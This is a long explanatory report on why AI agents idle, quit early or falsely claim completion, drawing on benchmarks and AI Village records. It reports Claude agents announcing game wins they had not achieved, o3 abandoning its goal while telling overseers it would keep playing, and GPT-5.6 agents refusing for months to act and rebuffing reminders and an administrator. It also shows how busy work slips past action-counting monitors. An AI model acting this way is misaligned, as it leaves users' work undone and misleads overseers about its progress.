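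This is more like a mistaken belief than a claim that contradicts the agent's own record. In the new session, the agent finds a working program but no list of what is missing. Anthropic's remedy is to write that list at the start. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), which organises conferences for developers, a first agent turns the request into files that persist between sessions, including a list of features.

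The developer blog mejba.me describes the rest of the procedure. The list has a couple of hundred entries, each with a flag that shows whether the feature works. Every session then follows the same steps:

1. Read the progress notes and the history of code changes.
2. Check that the existing program still runs.
3. Choose one feature and build it.
4. Test the feature as a user would, by operating the program in a browser.
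5. Mark the feature as passed and save the work.

With such a list, a reviewer can calculate coverage as in the 80-file case. If 60 of 200 features have passed, the project is 30% complete by this measure, regardless of what the agent reports. Some features will take more work than others, so the percentage is only a rough guide to the time remaining.

The weak point is that the agent marks its own features as passed, and each mark is a completion claim that can be false. A harness could accept a mark only if it comes with a test result from the current version of the code, which would make the marks more like Liu's certificates. Anthropic's later design uses separate agents for planning, coding and evaluation. The evaluator can still be wrong, but it can test a feature without relying on the coding agent's report.

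Anthropic's posts are engineering advice, not controlled experiments, so they are weak evidence of how much each step contributes. Some of the advice may also stop being useful as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic added context resets to the harness to prevent this, and now cites them as a fix based on an assumption that can become outdated. Teams that switch to a new model should therefore test whether they still need such workarounds. The feature list is likely to remain useful for longer, because even a more capable model needs to know what is left to build when it starts a new session.

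## Telling failure from justified waiting and quitting

An agent that stops after entering three of twelve invoices has quit prematurely if it could have entered the rest. If the other nine files are corrupt and nobody can replace them, stopping is right. If someone has promised to resend them by noon, the agent should wait. The agent has entered three invoices in all three cases, so a reviewer needs other information to decide whether it should have carried on.

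### A rule for continuing

At any step, continuing is worthwhile if:

```
chance of success from here x value of success > expected cost of continuing
```

The cost of continuing includes tokens, money, people's time and any damage the agent might do by trying. It leaves out what the agent has already spent, because stopping won't recover that. Suppose a finished task is worth $20 and continuing would cost $3. The agent should continue if its chance of success is above 15%. If continuing would cost only $1, a chance above 5% is enough.

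An agent should stop if the task is impossible, even if the next step would use few resources. Stopping can also be right when success is possible but very unlikely, because continuing would use too many resources.

Waiting is one way to continue a task, so the agent should compare it with whatever else it could do in the meantime. It is often the best choice when the agent can't make the awaited event happen sooner. But waiting can waste opportunities even when it seems harmless. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee in Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

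Estimating the chance of success is the hard part. If a one-cent check could raise the estimate from 5% to 60%, the agent should run it before deciding.

### Waiting for something to happen

Most agent tests can't show whether an agent waits well, because nothing in them changes unless the agent acts. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, a test from Microsoft Research, built ten imitation websites that change by themselves. Emails arrive, share prices move and new songs appear while the agent watches. The agent reports to its user by opening a contact form, which ends the run. There are 100 tasks of three kinds:

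- In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share price reaches $500. It passes if it opens the form at any time after the event.
- In 42 active tasks, it also has to do something, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment. A program checks the website's database to see whether it did.
- In 20 no-op tasks, the event never happens. The agent passes if the simulation ends without it having opened the form.

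The no-op tasks penalise guessing. Without them, an agent could do well on the passive tasks by waiting nine and a half minutes and then reporting the event, regardless of what it had seen.

A run normally lasts up to ten minutes, but a setting called the speed factor can stretch it. The server divides the time of each event by this factor. At a factor of 0.25, an event planned for minute 8 happens in minute 32, and the run lasts up to 40 minutes. Comparing runs at different factors shows how the same agent copes with a longer wait for the same events.

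Maldaner and colleagues gave each agent one of two waiting tools. The `sleep` tool pauses for as many seconds as the agent chooses, after which the model looks at the page and decides what to do. The `wait_for` tool takes a condition, such as "a new email to arrive", and a time limit. A program then compares the page's text with a saved copy about once a second, and asks the model only about changes it hasn't yet assessed. These are the results for ten-minute runs:

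| Model and tool | All tasks passed | No-op | Passive | Active | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | 75% | 95% | 92% | 50% | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.4, `sleep` | 68% | 70% | 76% | 60% | $1.17 |
| GPT-4o, `wait_for` | 48% | 95% | 63% | 12% | $0.13 |
| GPT-4o, `sleep` | 46% | 100% | 53% | 14% | $0.29 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, `wait_for` | 48% | 95% | 50% | 24% | $0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, `sleep` | 49% | 95% | 39% | 36% | $0.02 |

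GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort, and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the comparison between the tools is more useful than the scores.

Agents with `sleep` cost more because they paused for only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls with `sleep` and 6 with `wait_for`. Its median reaction was about nine seconds faster with `sleep`, but few tasks would justify the extra cost. The cost gap grew in the 40-minute runs, where the median was $4.65 with `sleep` and $0.48 with `wait_for`. The agent also passed only 56 tasks with `sleep`, compared with 69 with `wait_for`.

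Any agent that checks at fixed intervals has to choose between checking often and noticing events late. Checking every ten seconds for 40 minutes takes 240 checks. Checking every five minutes takes eight, but the agent then notices the event two and a half minutes late on average. That delay is fine for a weekly report but far too long for a share price that may dip only briefly. The `wait_for` tool largely avoids the trade-off because comparing two texts takes almost no compute.

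GPT-5.4 with `sleep` also quit early, failing six of the 20 no-op tasks. In one, it opened the contact form to say that it had checked the chats and found no message in which Diana Miller mentioned the user. This was true, but the task was to keep watching. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, Microsoft's post about the test, describes this as acknowledging that the condition had not been met but submitting anyway.

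The `sleep` tool may encourage early stopping because the model has to decide after every pause whether to go on. If it had a 1% chance of stopping wrongly at each decision, it would stop wrongly in about 6% of runs with six decisions and 18% of runs with 20. In the 40-minute runs, most failures with `sleep` were early stops. But the tool can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and Qwen rarely or never failed a no-op task with it.

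GPT-5.4 passed fewer active tasks with `wait_for` (21) than with `sleep` (25), probably because `wait_for` watches one page and the information in active tasks is often behind a click. A difference of four tasks could also be chance.

A high no-op score doesn't prove that an agent is patient, because an agent that did nothing would pass every no-op task and fail all the others. GPT-4o with `sleep` passed all 20 no-op tasks but only about six of the 42 active ones, and in at least one run it made no tool calls. A reviewer reading an ordinary record should therefore check when the awaited event happened and what the agent did next. Waiting before the event was justified if the agent had nothing more useful to do. If it was still waiting long afterwards, it was idling, even if it had been right to wait at first.

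### Stopping a run that will probably fail

An agent that could tell early that it was going to fail could stop and skip the remaining steps. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run to the model that had produced it. At each turn, they showed the model only what had happened so far and asked it to estimate how much more of its budget it would need. It could answer with a range or "impossible".

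The runs came from four tasks. In Sokoban, the agent has to solve a box-pushing puzzle. In Search-R1, it has to answer questions that require web-style searches, and in SWE-bench, it has to fix real software issues. In Warehouse, it runs a supply business with limits on money, time and storage space.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run at the first "impossible". This policy can stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) or continue one that will fail (a false continue).

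| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False-abort rate | Failed runs never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% | 63% |

The policy lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but had the highest false-abort rate, while Opus saved the fewest tokens and had the lowest false-abort rate.

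The last column, derived from the published counts, shows that false continues were common for every model. When models recognised failure, they usually did so late. After using 60% of the budget, they still judged failing runs feasible more than 70% of the time, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. All five models also tended to underestimate how much budget they still needed.

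If 40 of 100 runs would fail and each failure uses one million tokens, the policy would save 28% to 64% of those 40 million tokens, or 11.2 to 25.6 million. It would also lose about two to four successes. If the smaller loss goes with the smaller saving, the policy saves six or seven million tokens per lost success, or $30 to $35 at an assumed $5 per million. It would then make sense for a task worth $10, but not for one worth $500 unless the user can rerun it.

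Both the savings and the losses vary greatly by task. Warehouse accounts for 545 of the 562 false alarms across the five models. That task has no natural definition of success, so Lin and colleagues gave each finished run a randomly drawn cash target and resource limits, chosen so that half the runs would fall short. The agent had not been working towards that target. SWE-bench, which is closer to everyday work, had no false alarms, and its savings ranged from 7% for Qwen3 to 51% for Gemini.

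The false-abort rate is also easy to misread because it is measured per turn, while one false alarm is enough to end a run. In Warehouse, GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms in 1,279 turns, or 13.8%. Those turns appear to come from 128 runs, with at most ten from each, and only 64 of the runs met their target. Since each run can contain at most ten false alarms, the policy would have stopped at least 18 of those 64 runs, or 28%. The average loss looks small because the other three tasks had few false alarms.

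Lin and colleagues tested the policy only on recorded runs. In live use, asking the model for a forecast at every turn would use tokens that were not subtracted from the savings, and it might change how the agent behaves.

"Impossible" here means only that this run can't succeed within its budget. A fresh attempt or a larger budget might still work. An agent that stops for this reason should say that it is running out of budget, because a user who reads that the task can't be done may give up on it.

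### Predicting failure from inside the model

Because models recognise failure late, Ruan, Huang and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in *Doomed from the Start* (July 2026). As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Ruan and colleagues reported that a probe, here a simple statistical classifier, can use them to predict whether a run will fail. The probe calculates a failure score from the hidden state at the end of the agent's action. After each of the first six rounds, the harness stops the run if the score is above a threshold.

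The experiments tested three small open models on TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from recipes, and WebShop, where it buys products that match a request. Each combination of model and task had 800 runs.

The probe often detected failure before it was visible in the agent's behaviour. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored a failing run higher than a successful one 86% of the time after a single round, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only outward signs, such as error messages and the length of responses, was barely better than guessing then. It became useful around the third or fourth round, by which time more than a third of the runs had ended. The probe doesn't always work so early. For Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, it was little better than guessing for the first two rounds.

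The method also lets the user set a recall target, the share of successful runs that should survive all six checks. The target has to cover the whole run because false aborts can accumulate. If two checks each let through 98% of successful runs, together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

| Task and model | Tokens saved at 90% recall | Tokens saved at 95% recall |
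|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

These are shares of all tokens, whereas Lin and colleagues counted only tokens in failed runs. In the example of 100 runs, if the 60 successful ones also used a million tokens each, stopping at "impossible" would save about 11% to 26% of the total. The tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe is better. The probe's losses could also be larger, since a 90% target would lose about six of the 60 successes and a 95% target about three.

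The probe also needs complete runs to learn from, and collecting them costs money. Ruan and colleagues give a formula for the number of later runs needed to recover that cost:

```
runs to break even = cost of the training data
                     / (share saved x average cost of a run - monitoring cost per run)
```

If the data cost as much as 800 ordinary runs, the probe saves 45% of the cost of a run, and monitoring adds 5%, the net saving is 40% per run and the user breaks even after 800/0.40, or 2,000 runs. To certify with 95% confidence that a policy keeps 99% of successes, the user also needs at least 299 successful runs that were not used to set it up. Certifying that it keeps 95% of successes takes at least 59.

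So far, the evidence comes from models with at most seven billion parameters and runs of at most 20 rounds. In a harder third environment, a 95% target saved 10.7% of tokens with Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% with Qwen3-1.7B. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies normally don't have when they use a closed model through its provider. Ruan and colleagues measured the savings on recorded runs, so the effects on speed and total cost are unknown.

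### Checking the belief behind the decision

An agent that gives up usually states a reason that a reviewer can examine, whereas a probe's score comes with none. In Vending-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote at message 1,729 of 2,000 that it was down to its "last few dollars" and that the business was close to collapse. According to Backlund and Petersson, it still had about half of its starting balance, or roughly $250.

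Giving up might have been reasonable if the agent had only a few dollars, because it could hardly have bought more stock. But $250 would have covered the daily fee for about four months, or paid for two orders like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchase of 60 cans of Red Bull for $117. Gemini could have corrected its mistake with a single call to its balance-checking tool. Its despairing tone makes this a loud failure, but an agent that calmly reported the same false balance would be just as wrong to quit.

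An agent can also quit because it is wrong about the rules. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided to close the business, believing that ten days without sales would count as failure. The actual condition was ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. It still had $476 when it complained about a $2 charge after the supposed closure.

This fictional record shows a better basis for quitting:

```
step 210  check_balance()      -> $1.40
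step 211  check_storage()      -> empty
step 212  check_machine()      -> no stock, no cash
step 213  read_email()         -> no deliveries due, no credit offered
step 214  submit("Out of money and stock, with no orders pending.")
```

Just before stopping, the agent checked every fact it gave as a reason. Quitting would still have been justified if the supplier later turned out to have sent an unannounced delivery, because the agent had no way of knowing. But an agent that guesses it has run out of money and happens to be right has still made a poor decision, because the same habit, repeated across many runs, will end some that could have succeeded.

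To apply this test, a reviewer finds the belief behind the decision and looks for the latest tool result that supports it. A balance from three weeks ago isn't enough if the agent has sold goods since then. If no result supports the belief, the reviewer considers what a check would have cost. Skipping a one-cent check before abandoning a $20 task is hard to defend, but an agent can reasonably stop without checking if the check would cost more than the task is worth.

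Even when an agent has checked a belief, that belief must also support its decision. GPT-5.4 looked through the chats before it correctly reported that Diana Miller had not mentioned the user. But the lack of a mention was a reason to keep waiting. To justify stopping, the agent would have needed evidence that the message could no longer arrive or was not worth watching for any longer.

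## Comparing models: dropped goals in open-ended computer use

In Vending-Bench, three agents made the same mistake about a delivery but reacted differently. The Gemini agent misjudged its balance, the Sonnet agent closed its business, and o3-mini stopped making valid calls. Given these differences, quiet failure might seem to be a tendency of certain models, perhaps OpenAI's or small ones.

### One mistake, three reactions

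Each agent assumed that goods still in transit had arrived. Its sub-agent then had nothing to restock the machine with and reported errors. Backlund and Petersson found that failures usually began this way in both strong and weak models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for emergency contacts, announced that the business was closing, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. o3-mini ended up writing about tool calls instead of making them. Gemini 1.5 Pro sent despairing messages and gave up.

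This is the closest comparison available, because all three agents had the same tools, instructions and setback. But it compares single runs, and Sonnet's own runs differed. In its second-shortest run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new location, but sales were poor because it hadn't understood how to stock the machine. That looks more like a misdirected project than a meltdown. Even the FBI run eventually went quiet. By message 471 Sonnet was answering the continuation prompt with a note about "complete silence", and its last message, number 1,076, was empty.

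Five runs per model are too few to establish a fixed trait. If two models both stop making valid calls in 20% of their runs, there is a 44% chance that, in five runs each, one shows the failure at least once and the other never does. The comparison of how o3-mini and Sonnet fail is based on even fewer runs, about three failed ones.

The evidence that o3-mini idles is a little broader, since the model also idled for stretches of its best run. But Backlund and Petersson saw similar swings in tool use across most models.

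### Games week in the AI Village

The AI Village follows each model for much longer. Sage, the non-profit behind AI Digest, started it in April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat shared with the other agents. Sage sets a goal, such as organising an event or selling merchandise. In 2025 these goals lasted between 20 and 80 hours.

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, after every 40 actions the harness encourages the agent to write down whatever it chooses to remember. The agent then starts a new session with these notes in its prompt. The notes carry over when Sage changes the goal.

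In August 2025, Sage asked seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week, running them for three hours a day over five days. Binksmith reports that they won none. Agents from all three of the largest American developers failed quietly, though in different ways:

| Agent | What it did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Spent 1.5 of the 5 days writing a scoresheet and trying to share it | Idling |
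| o3 | Spent almost the whole week looking for an old spreadsheet that probably never existed | Idling |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tried over 19 games and abandoned most after misclicking, which it took for bugs | Premature quitting |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Announced a win at Mahjong Solitaire without matching a single pair | False completion claim |
| Claude Opus 4 | Announced a win at Minesweeper with four of the ten mines flagged | False completion claim |

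The hours o3 spent working on a spreadsheet count as idling because it took no useful action on its assigned goal, which was to play games. Sage noticed on the first day that o3 was off task and told it to follow the goal. The agent played 2048 for one session and wrote in the chat that it would keep playing, but then immediately returned to its search, so anyone reading only the chat would have thought the reminder had worked.

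Part of the cause was that o3 had added the new goal to its notes but kept its old to-do items about the spreadsheet, so it still treated them as current. Gemini's notes, by contrast, lost a useful instruction. Sage had told Gemini to assume that it was at fault when something didn't work, and this helped for a while. But the instruction disappeared after many rewrites of the notes, and Gemini went back to blaming bugs.

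### Why busy work looks healthy

A monitor that counts actions would have had no complaint about o3. This fictional log shows the problem:

```
session   activity                                  actions   serves the goal
 1        search Google Drive for a spreadsheet       58         no
 2        play 2048                                   40         yes
 3        scroll through browser history              62         no
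```

All 160 actions are valid, the screen keeps changing, and the agent is never inactive. Neither a check for idle periods nor a loop detector that ignores scrolling through new text would flag this agent. Only 40 of the 160 actions (25%) serve the goal, and a reviewer can't calculate that share without knowing the goal.

Some activities are hard to classify. GPT-5's scoresheet was related to the contest, because it was meant to track which agent was winning. One way to decide is to ask what would have changed if the agent had succeeded. If GPT-5 had made a perfect scoresheet and shared it with everyone, it still would not have completed any games by doing so.

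A summary written by a language model can miss the problem too. AI Digest's timeline of the Village has summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entry for games week lists Claude Opus 4.1 as the probable winner for finishing Mahjong Solitaire, a false claim that Binksmith had checked and rejected. The same entry correctly describes o3's futile search.

### What changed in newer models

By the end of 2025 the agents were more effective. In her review of that year, Tekofsky writes that o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a budget, but that GPT-5.2 had shown neither failure. Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without the distress that Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown. Agents in general stayed on task longer, though they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

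GPT-5.2 had less time to fail than o3. It joined after mid-November 2025, and the review came out on 2 February 2026, so its record covered less than three months. o3 joined in April 2025 and stayed for most of the year.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, May 2026) compares two fundraising goals a year apart. In 2025, GPT-4o kept "falling asleep" and GPT-4.1 kept looping. GPT-5.4 did neither, but it repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on, which was a new kind of busy work. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, arrived in the last days of the second goal, spammed message boards for agents, and then waited.

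Much of Claude Opus's activity had little to do with the goal of raising money. It joined a small blogging platform for AI agents, who were unlikely to donate, and wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments there. The fundraising agents raised $510 in total, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, so it isn't a measure of the agents' ability.

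The longest recorded waits in the Village are more recent and come from OpenAI models. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra*, a November 2026 profile of the agent, describes about four months in which Terra's goal was to maximise views on its YouTube channel. Terra published a short video on the first day and had three by the end. It argued that uploading more before the viewing data had matured would be "performative". The Village now sends an automatic message when an agent appears to be idle, and Terra replied with polite objections, at times dozens a day. When a human administrator asked about this, Terra agreed that waiting shouldn't become a default, but it continued to wait.

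GPT-5.6 Luna had the goal of building relationships with agents outside the Village. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the model posted one public message to each of six projects, received no replies, and never followed up. It then said it would act only if explicitly invited, and waited for weeks. It answered one automatic reminder with "I'm not idling by default; I'm enforcing the consent boundary for my assigned goal."

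Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the stories in both profiles, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies, but the counts next to them are more dependable. Terra averaged 140 computer actions an hour over 690 hours, and Luna averaged 134 over 770 hours. AI Digest doesn't break these down by month, so they don't show how active the agents were while they waited. Still, both agents would have looked busy to anyone monitoring only the hourly average.

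Neither agent had a good reason to wait so long. Terra could have made another video at any time. Luna was more constrained because agents need Sage's approval to contact people, but as of June 2026 they could contact AI agents outside the Village without it.

The same idling can be justified under a different goal. In November, Sage asked the agents to take a census of the world's AI agents, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in charge. According to Luna's notes, the two leads told everyone in Luna's room to stand still and told Luna not to touch the census without an assignment that named Luna. If the notes are accurate, Luna was following orders that week, even though session titles such as "Await Luna-specific assignment" look like more of the earlier idling.

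### One agent and one memory

Tekofsky describes the Village as a source of existence proofs, which show that a behaviour occurs but not how often. Each model has only one agent and one set of notes, so a habit may come from what that agent happened to write down. While competing to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded one interface error after another and came to assume that its next misclick would be another bug. A fresh copy of the model might not have done so.

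*Is this machine playing?* (2026) placed 13 identical Claude Code agents in the same simulated world with the same starting conditions and ran each for about 30 hours. They took up different activities at different times. An observer who saw only one of them could easily have mistaken its choice of activities for the model's character.

The agents also influence each other. In 2025, o3 made up a list of 93 contacts for an event, and the other agents accepted that it existed and spent more than eight hours searching for it. Gemini's complaints about broken interfaces led others to doubt that their own computers were working. An agent that abandons its goal in the Village may be reacting to a message from another agent.

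Tekofsky's other two cautions concern the tools. The harness is general-purpose, so an agent might do better with one built for the task. Agents in 2025 were also especially weak at operating software through the screen. For most of two weeks, Gemini could not list a product because it kept misclicking. It might have succeeded with a tool that submitted the listing directly.

Sage partially checked the harness by running a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent in one based on Claude Code. Over four months, it noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents. This is reassuring, but it's an impression of one model, and Opus 4.5 wasn't among the agents known for dropping their goals.

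### OpenAI's models or smaller models?

There is some evidence of a pattern among OpenAI's models. o3-mini idled in Vending-Bench, o3 and GPT-5 abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra waited for weeks or months. Other Village profiles describe milder versions. AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* (2026) describes an agent that stopped at every ambiguity, and AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* (2026) lists hundreds of near-identical status updates among that agent's faults.

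But these examples cover several different behaviours, from searching for a lost spreadsheet to refusing to upload a video on principle. The agents also shared an environment with approval rules, automatic reminders and a long record of each other's habits, so caution that looks like a trait of OpenAI's models could partly be a response to the Village.

Results from simulated businesses point the other way. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench. But AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in the Village in November, the agent was waiting for an assignment addressed directly to it. In a shop, a daily bill and incoming orders make it clear what an agent should do next, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal has to decide whether anything needs doing. The setting probably matters at least as much as the developer.

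Other companies' models also fail quietly. Kimi K2.6 waited, Claude agents claimed victories they hadn't won, and Qwen3.7-Max left most of its time unused in one of the online-store tests. Anthropic's models can also be as quiet in chat as OpenAI's. AI Digest's figures range from 0.2 to 9.6 messages per hour among Anthropic's models and from 0.6 to 5.5 among OpenAI's, and Claude Opus 4.6 is the quietest of all.

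The evidence that small models fail more often is stronger than the evidence that they fail differently. They skip needed tools and get stuck in loops, as the small models did on OSWorld. In Vending-Bench, the models that Backlund and Petersson classed as secondary failed more often than the primary ones, but frequently in similar ways. Two of the secondary models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced some of the most dramatic messages in the test. Large models can also fail quietly, as GPT-5.5 did when it stopped early in OSWorld 2.0.

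Models do seem to have some stable habits. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses. They measured 318 features of the agents' actions and language, and used a statistical model to remove the effects of task and harness. A feature then had to pass three tests:

1. Two random halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages.
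2. Differences between models on one task tend to recur on others.
3. At least 10% of the remaining variation is between models.

Of the 318 features, 79 passed, and Zhao and colleagues reduced them to six factors, none of which measures idling. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 scored lowest on the factor called "energetic", but that factor comes from the agents' choice of words, and an agent can write flatly while working hard.

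The third test is also easy to pass. A feature can pass when 90% of its remaining variation is between runs of the same model, and such a feature would be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in any one run. Someone could apply the same three tests to idling by calculating the share of idle steps in each run. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs with several agents, so their results don't directly apply to the Village.

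### A fair comparison

A fair test would run every model in the same harness, on the same tasks, with empty notes at the start. Each agent should work alone in some runs and with other agents in the rest, to show how company affects its behavior. The harness should accept the call format that suits each model, because otherwise a formatting problem, like Grok 4's, would count as a lack of initiative. Special instructions also need care because they can make models harder to compare. For example, the Village gives Gemini agents an extra reminder about clicking, which may help them but makes it harder to compare them with the rest.

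The number of runs needed to compare two models depends on how much their failure rates differ. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 50% takes about 20 runs per model. Distinguishing 20% from 40% takes about 82 runs per model. A Vending-Bench run used around 25 million tokens, so 82 runs would use about two billion tokens per model.

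Comparing how models fail takes more runs, because only failed runs count. If one run in five fails, collecting 82 failures takes about 410 runs. A more efficient design would save the simulation's state on the morning of a late delivery and restart each model from that point many times. Each model should write its own history up to that morning, since it might imitate another model's text. Restarts from the same morning would share a history, so the test would need several saved mornings per model.

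Collecting runs from many sources is another way to avoid depending on one system. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 runs by many models in many harnesses. But the runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, which is too short to show the kind of idling that took Terra months.

The reviewer who labels the runs also shouldn't know which model produced them. A reviewer who expects despairing messages from Gemini and expects GPT-5 to stray from the task will tend to find examples. The tone of the messages can reveal the model even after its name is removed, so it would be better to label the stalls from the actions and results alone, then read the messages to decide whether each failure was loud or quiet.

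Language models can help with the volume, but they leave the evaluator many choices, such as which judge to use and how to word the categories. *Transect* (2026), from AISI and Meridian Labs, warns that these choices could make the results harder to reproduce. Its software stores the task description and the list of behaviours in a reusable file, separate from the choice of judge, so another team can apply the same categories with a different model.

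Sage has published more than a year of Village transcripts, so researchers could try blind labelling on them now, but they would first need to define when waiting counts as idling. In its timeline, AI Digest praised Gemini for more than 175 minutes of "productive silence" during a week in autumn 2025 when the agents gave each other therapy. A year later, the Village's automatic messages labelled Terra's silence as repeated idling. Both labels could be right, but to check them a labeller has to know what each agent could usefully have done at the time.

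## Finding the cause

An agent may idle because it lost track of a delivery date, because it had nothing to lose by waiting, or because a frozen tool gave it no result to respond to. These causes need different fixes but can leave similar records, so a reviewer can't choose a fix just from knowing that the agent idled.

The most direct test is to restart the agent from a saved point just before the failure, change one thing, and see whether it resumes the task. The reviewer also needs restarts with nothing changed, because a model's responses vary and some runs will recover by chance. If the agent resumes the task in 4 of 20 unchanged restarts and in 15 of 20 with more reasoning, the extra reasoning very probably helps. That doesn't prove too little reasoning caused the failure, since more reasoning can also help an agent get past some other problem.

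### Memory

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an agent losing information that drops out of its context window and overlooking information that is still there. In one of the paper's examples of overlooked information, an email agent had instructions never to reply to outside domains. Hundreds of turns later, it answered a polite enquiry from one, although the instruction was still in its context.

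Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs in four kinds of environment. The two kinds of memory failure, together with false assumptions, made up 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% were planning errors, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and earlier mistakes that built up. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 runs, so the split is approximate. Still, it suggests that memory problems cause a minority of failures on long tasks.

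Backlund and Petersson looked at memory in Vending-Bench by comparing the day each model's 30,000-token context filled up with the day it stopped selling:

| Model | Memory full (mean day) | Sales stop (mean day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
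| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

Backlund and Petersson argue that if growing input were the whole problem, sales should stop before the context is full, because the context stops growing after that. But Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context filled. The correlation between when the context fills and when sales stop is only 0.167.

Nine points are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, which includes both a strong positive relationship and a fairly strong negative one. Leaving out just Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to about 0.81. Both columns also depend on how busy the agent is, because an agent that does little each day takes more days to fill its context.

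The bigger problem is that the comparison is weak evidence about forgetting. An agent starts to lose old information on the day its context fills up, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that day, as we would expect if forgetting did some of the damage. Backlund and Petersson have reasonable evidence that growing input isn't the only cause, but they go too far when they suggest in their abstract that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

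GPT-4o mini also ran five times at each of three memory sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens), and it did worse with more memory. Five runs per setting are very few for a model whose results vary this much. At 30,000 tokens, two of the five runs increased their net worth and most of the others failed early. Even if two settings each had a 40% chance of success per run, their numbers of successes would differ by two or more about a third of the time.

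There is better evidence that long histories can do harm. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 56 web tasks that agents had already completed and split each into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, an agent finds hotels near an airport and later has to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks, up to a total of 150,000 tokens, and left the browser on the last unrelated page.

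Adding the unrelated records lowered agents' success rate from 40–50% to below 10% in the worst cases. GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, and o4-mini's from 46.2% to 21.2%. Across the experiment, both models got stuck in loops in more than 40% of runs.

Albayaydh and colleagues summarise this result as agents losing track of the goal rather than failing to retrieve information. But Chung and colleagues count a retrieval failure whenever the agent doesn't return to the right website, which happened in 40% to 72% of runs, depending on the model. In many of those runs, the agent continued the last unrelated task.

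The two sets of results are compatible. Chung and colleagues used up to five times as much text as Vending-Bench's standard setting, most of it deliberately irrelevant, and their agent needed one fact from near the beginning. A vending agent's history is about its own business, and the agent can check its stock or balance at any time. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

To test for a memory problem, a reviewer reads the exact text the model received at the failing step and looks for the fact required for that step. If the fact is missing, the reviewer adds it and restarts. If it is there but far back, the reviewer repeats it at the end of the prompt. Chung and colleagues tried something similar by having the model summarise the relevant history before each step, which modestly helped three of the four models at 150,000 tokens.

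### Running short of context

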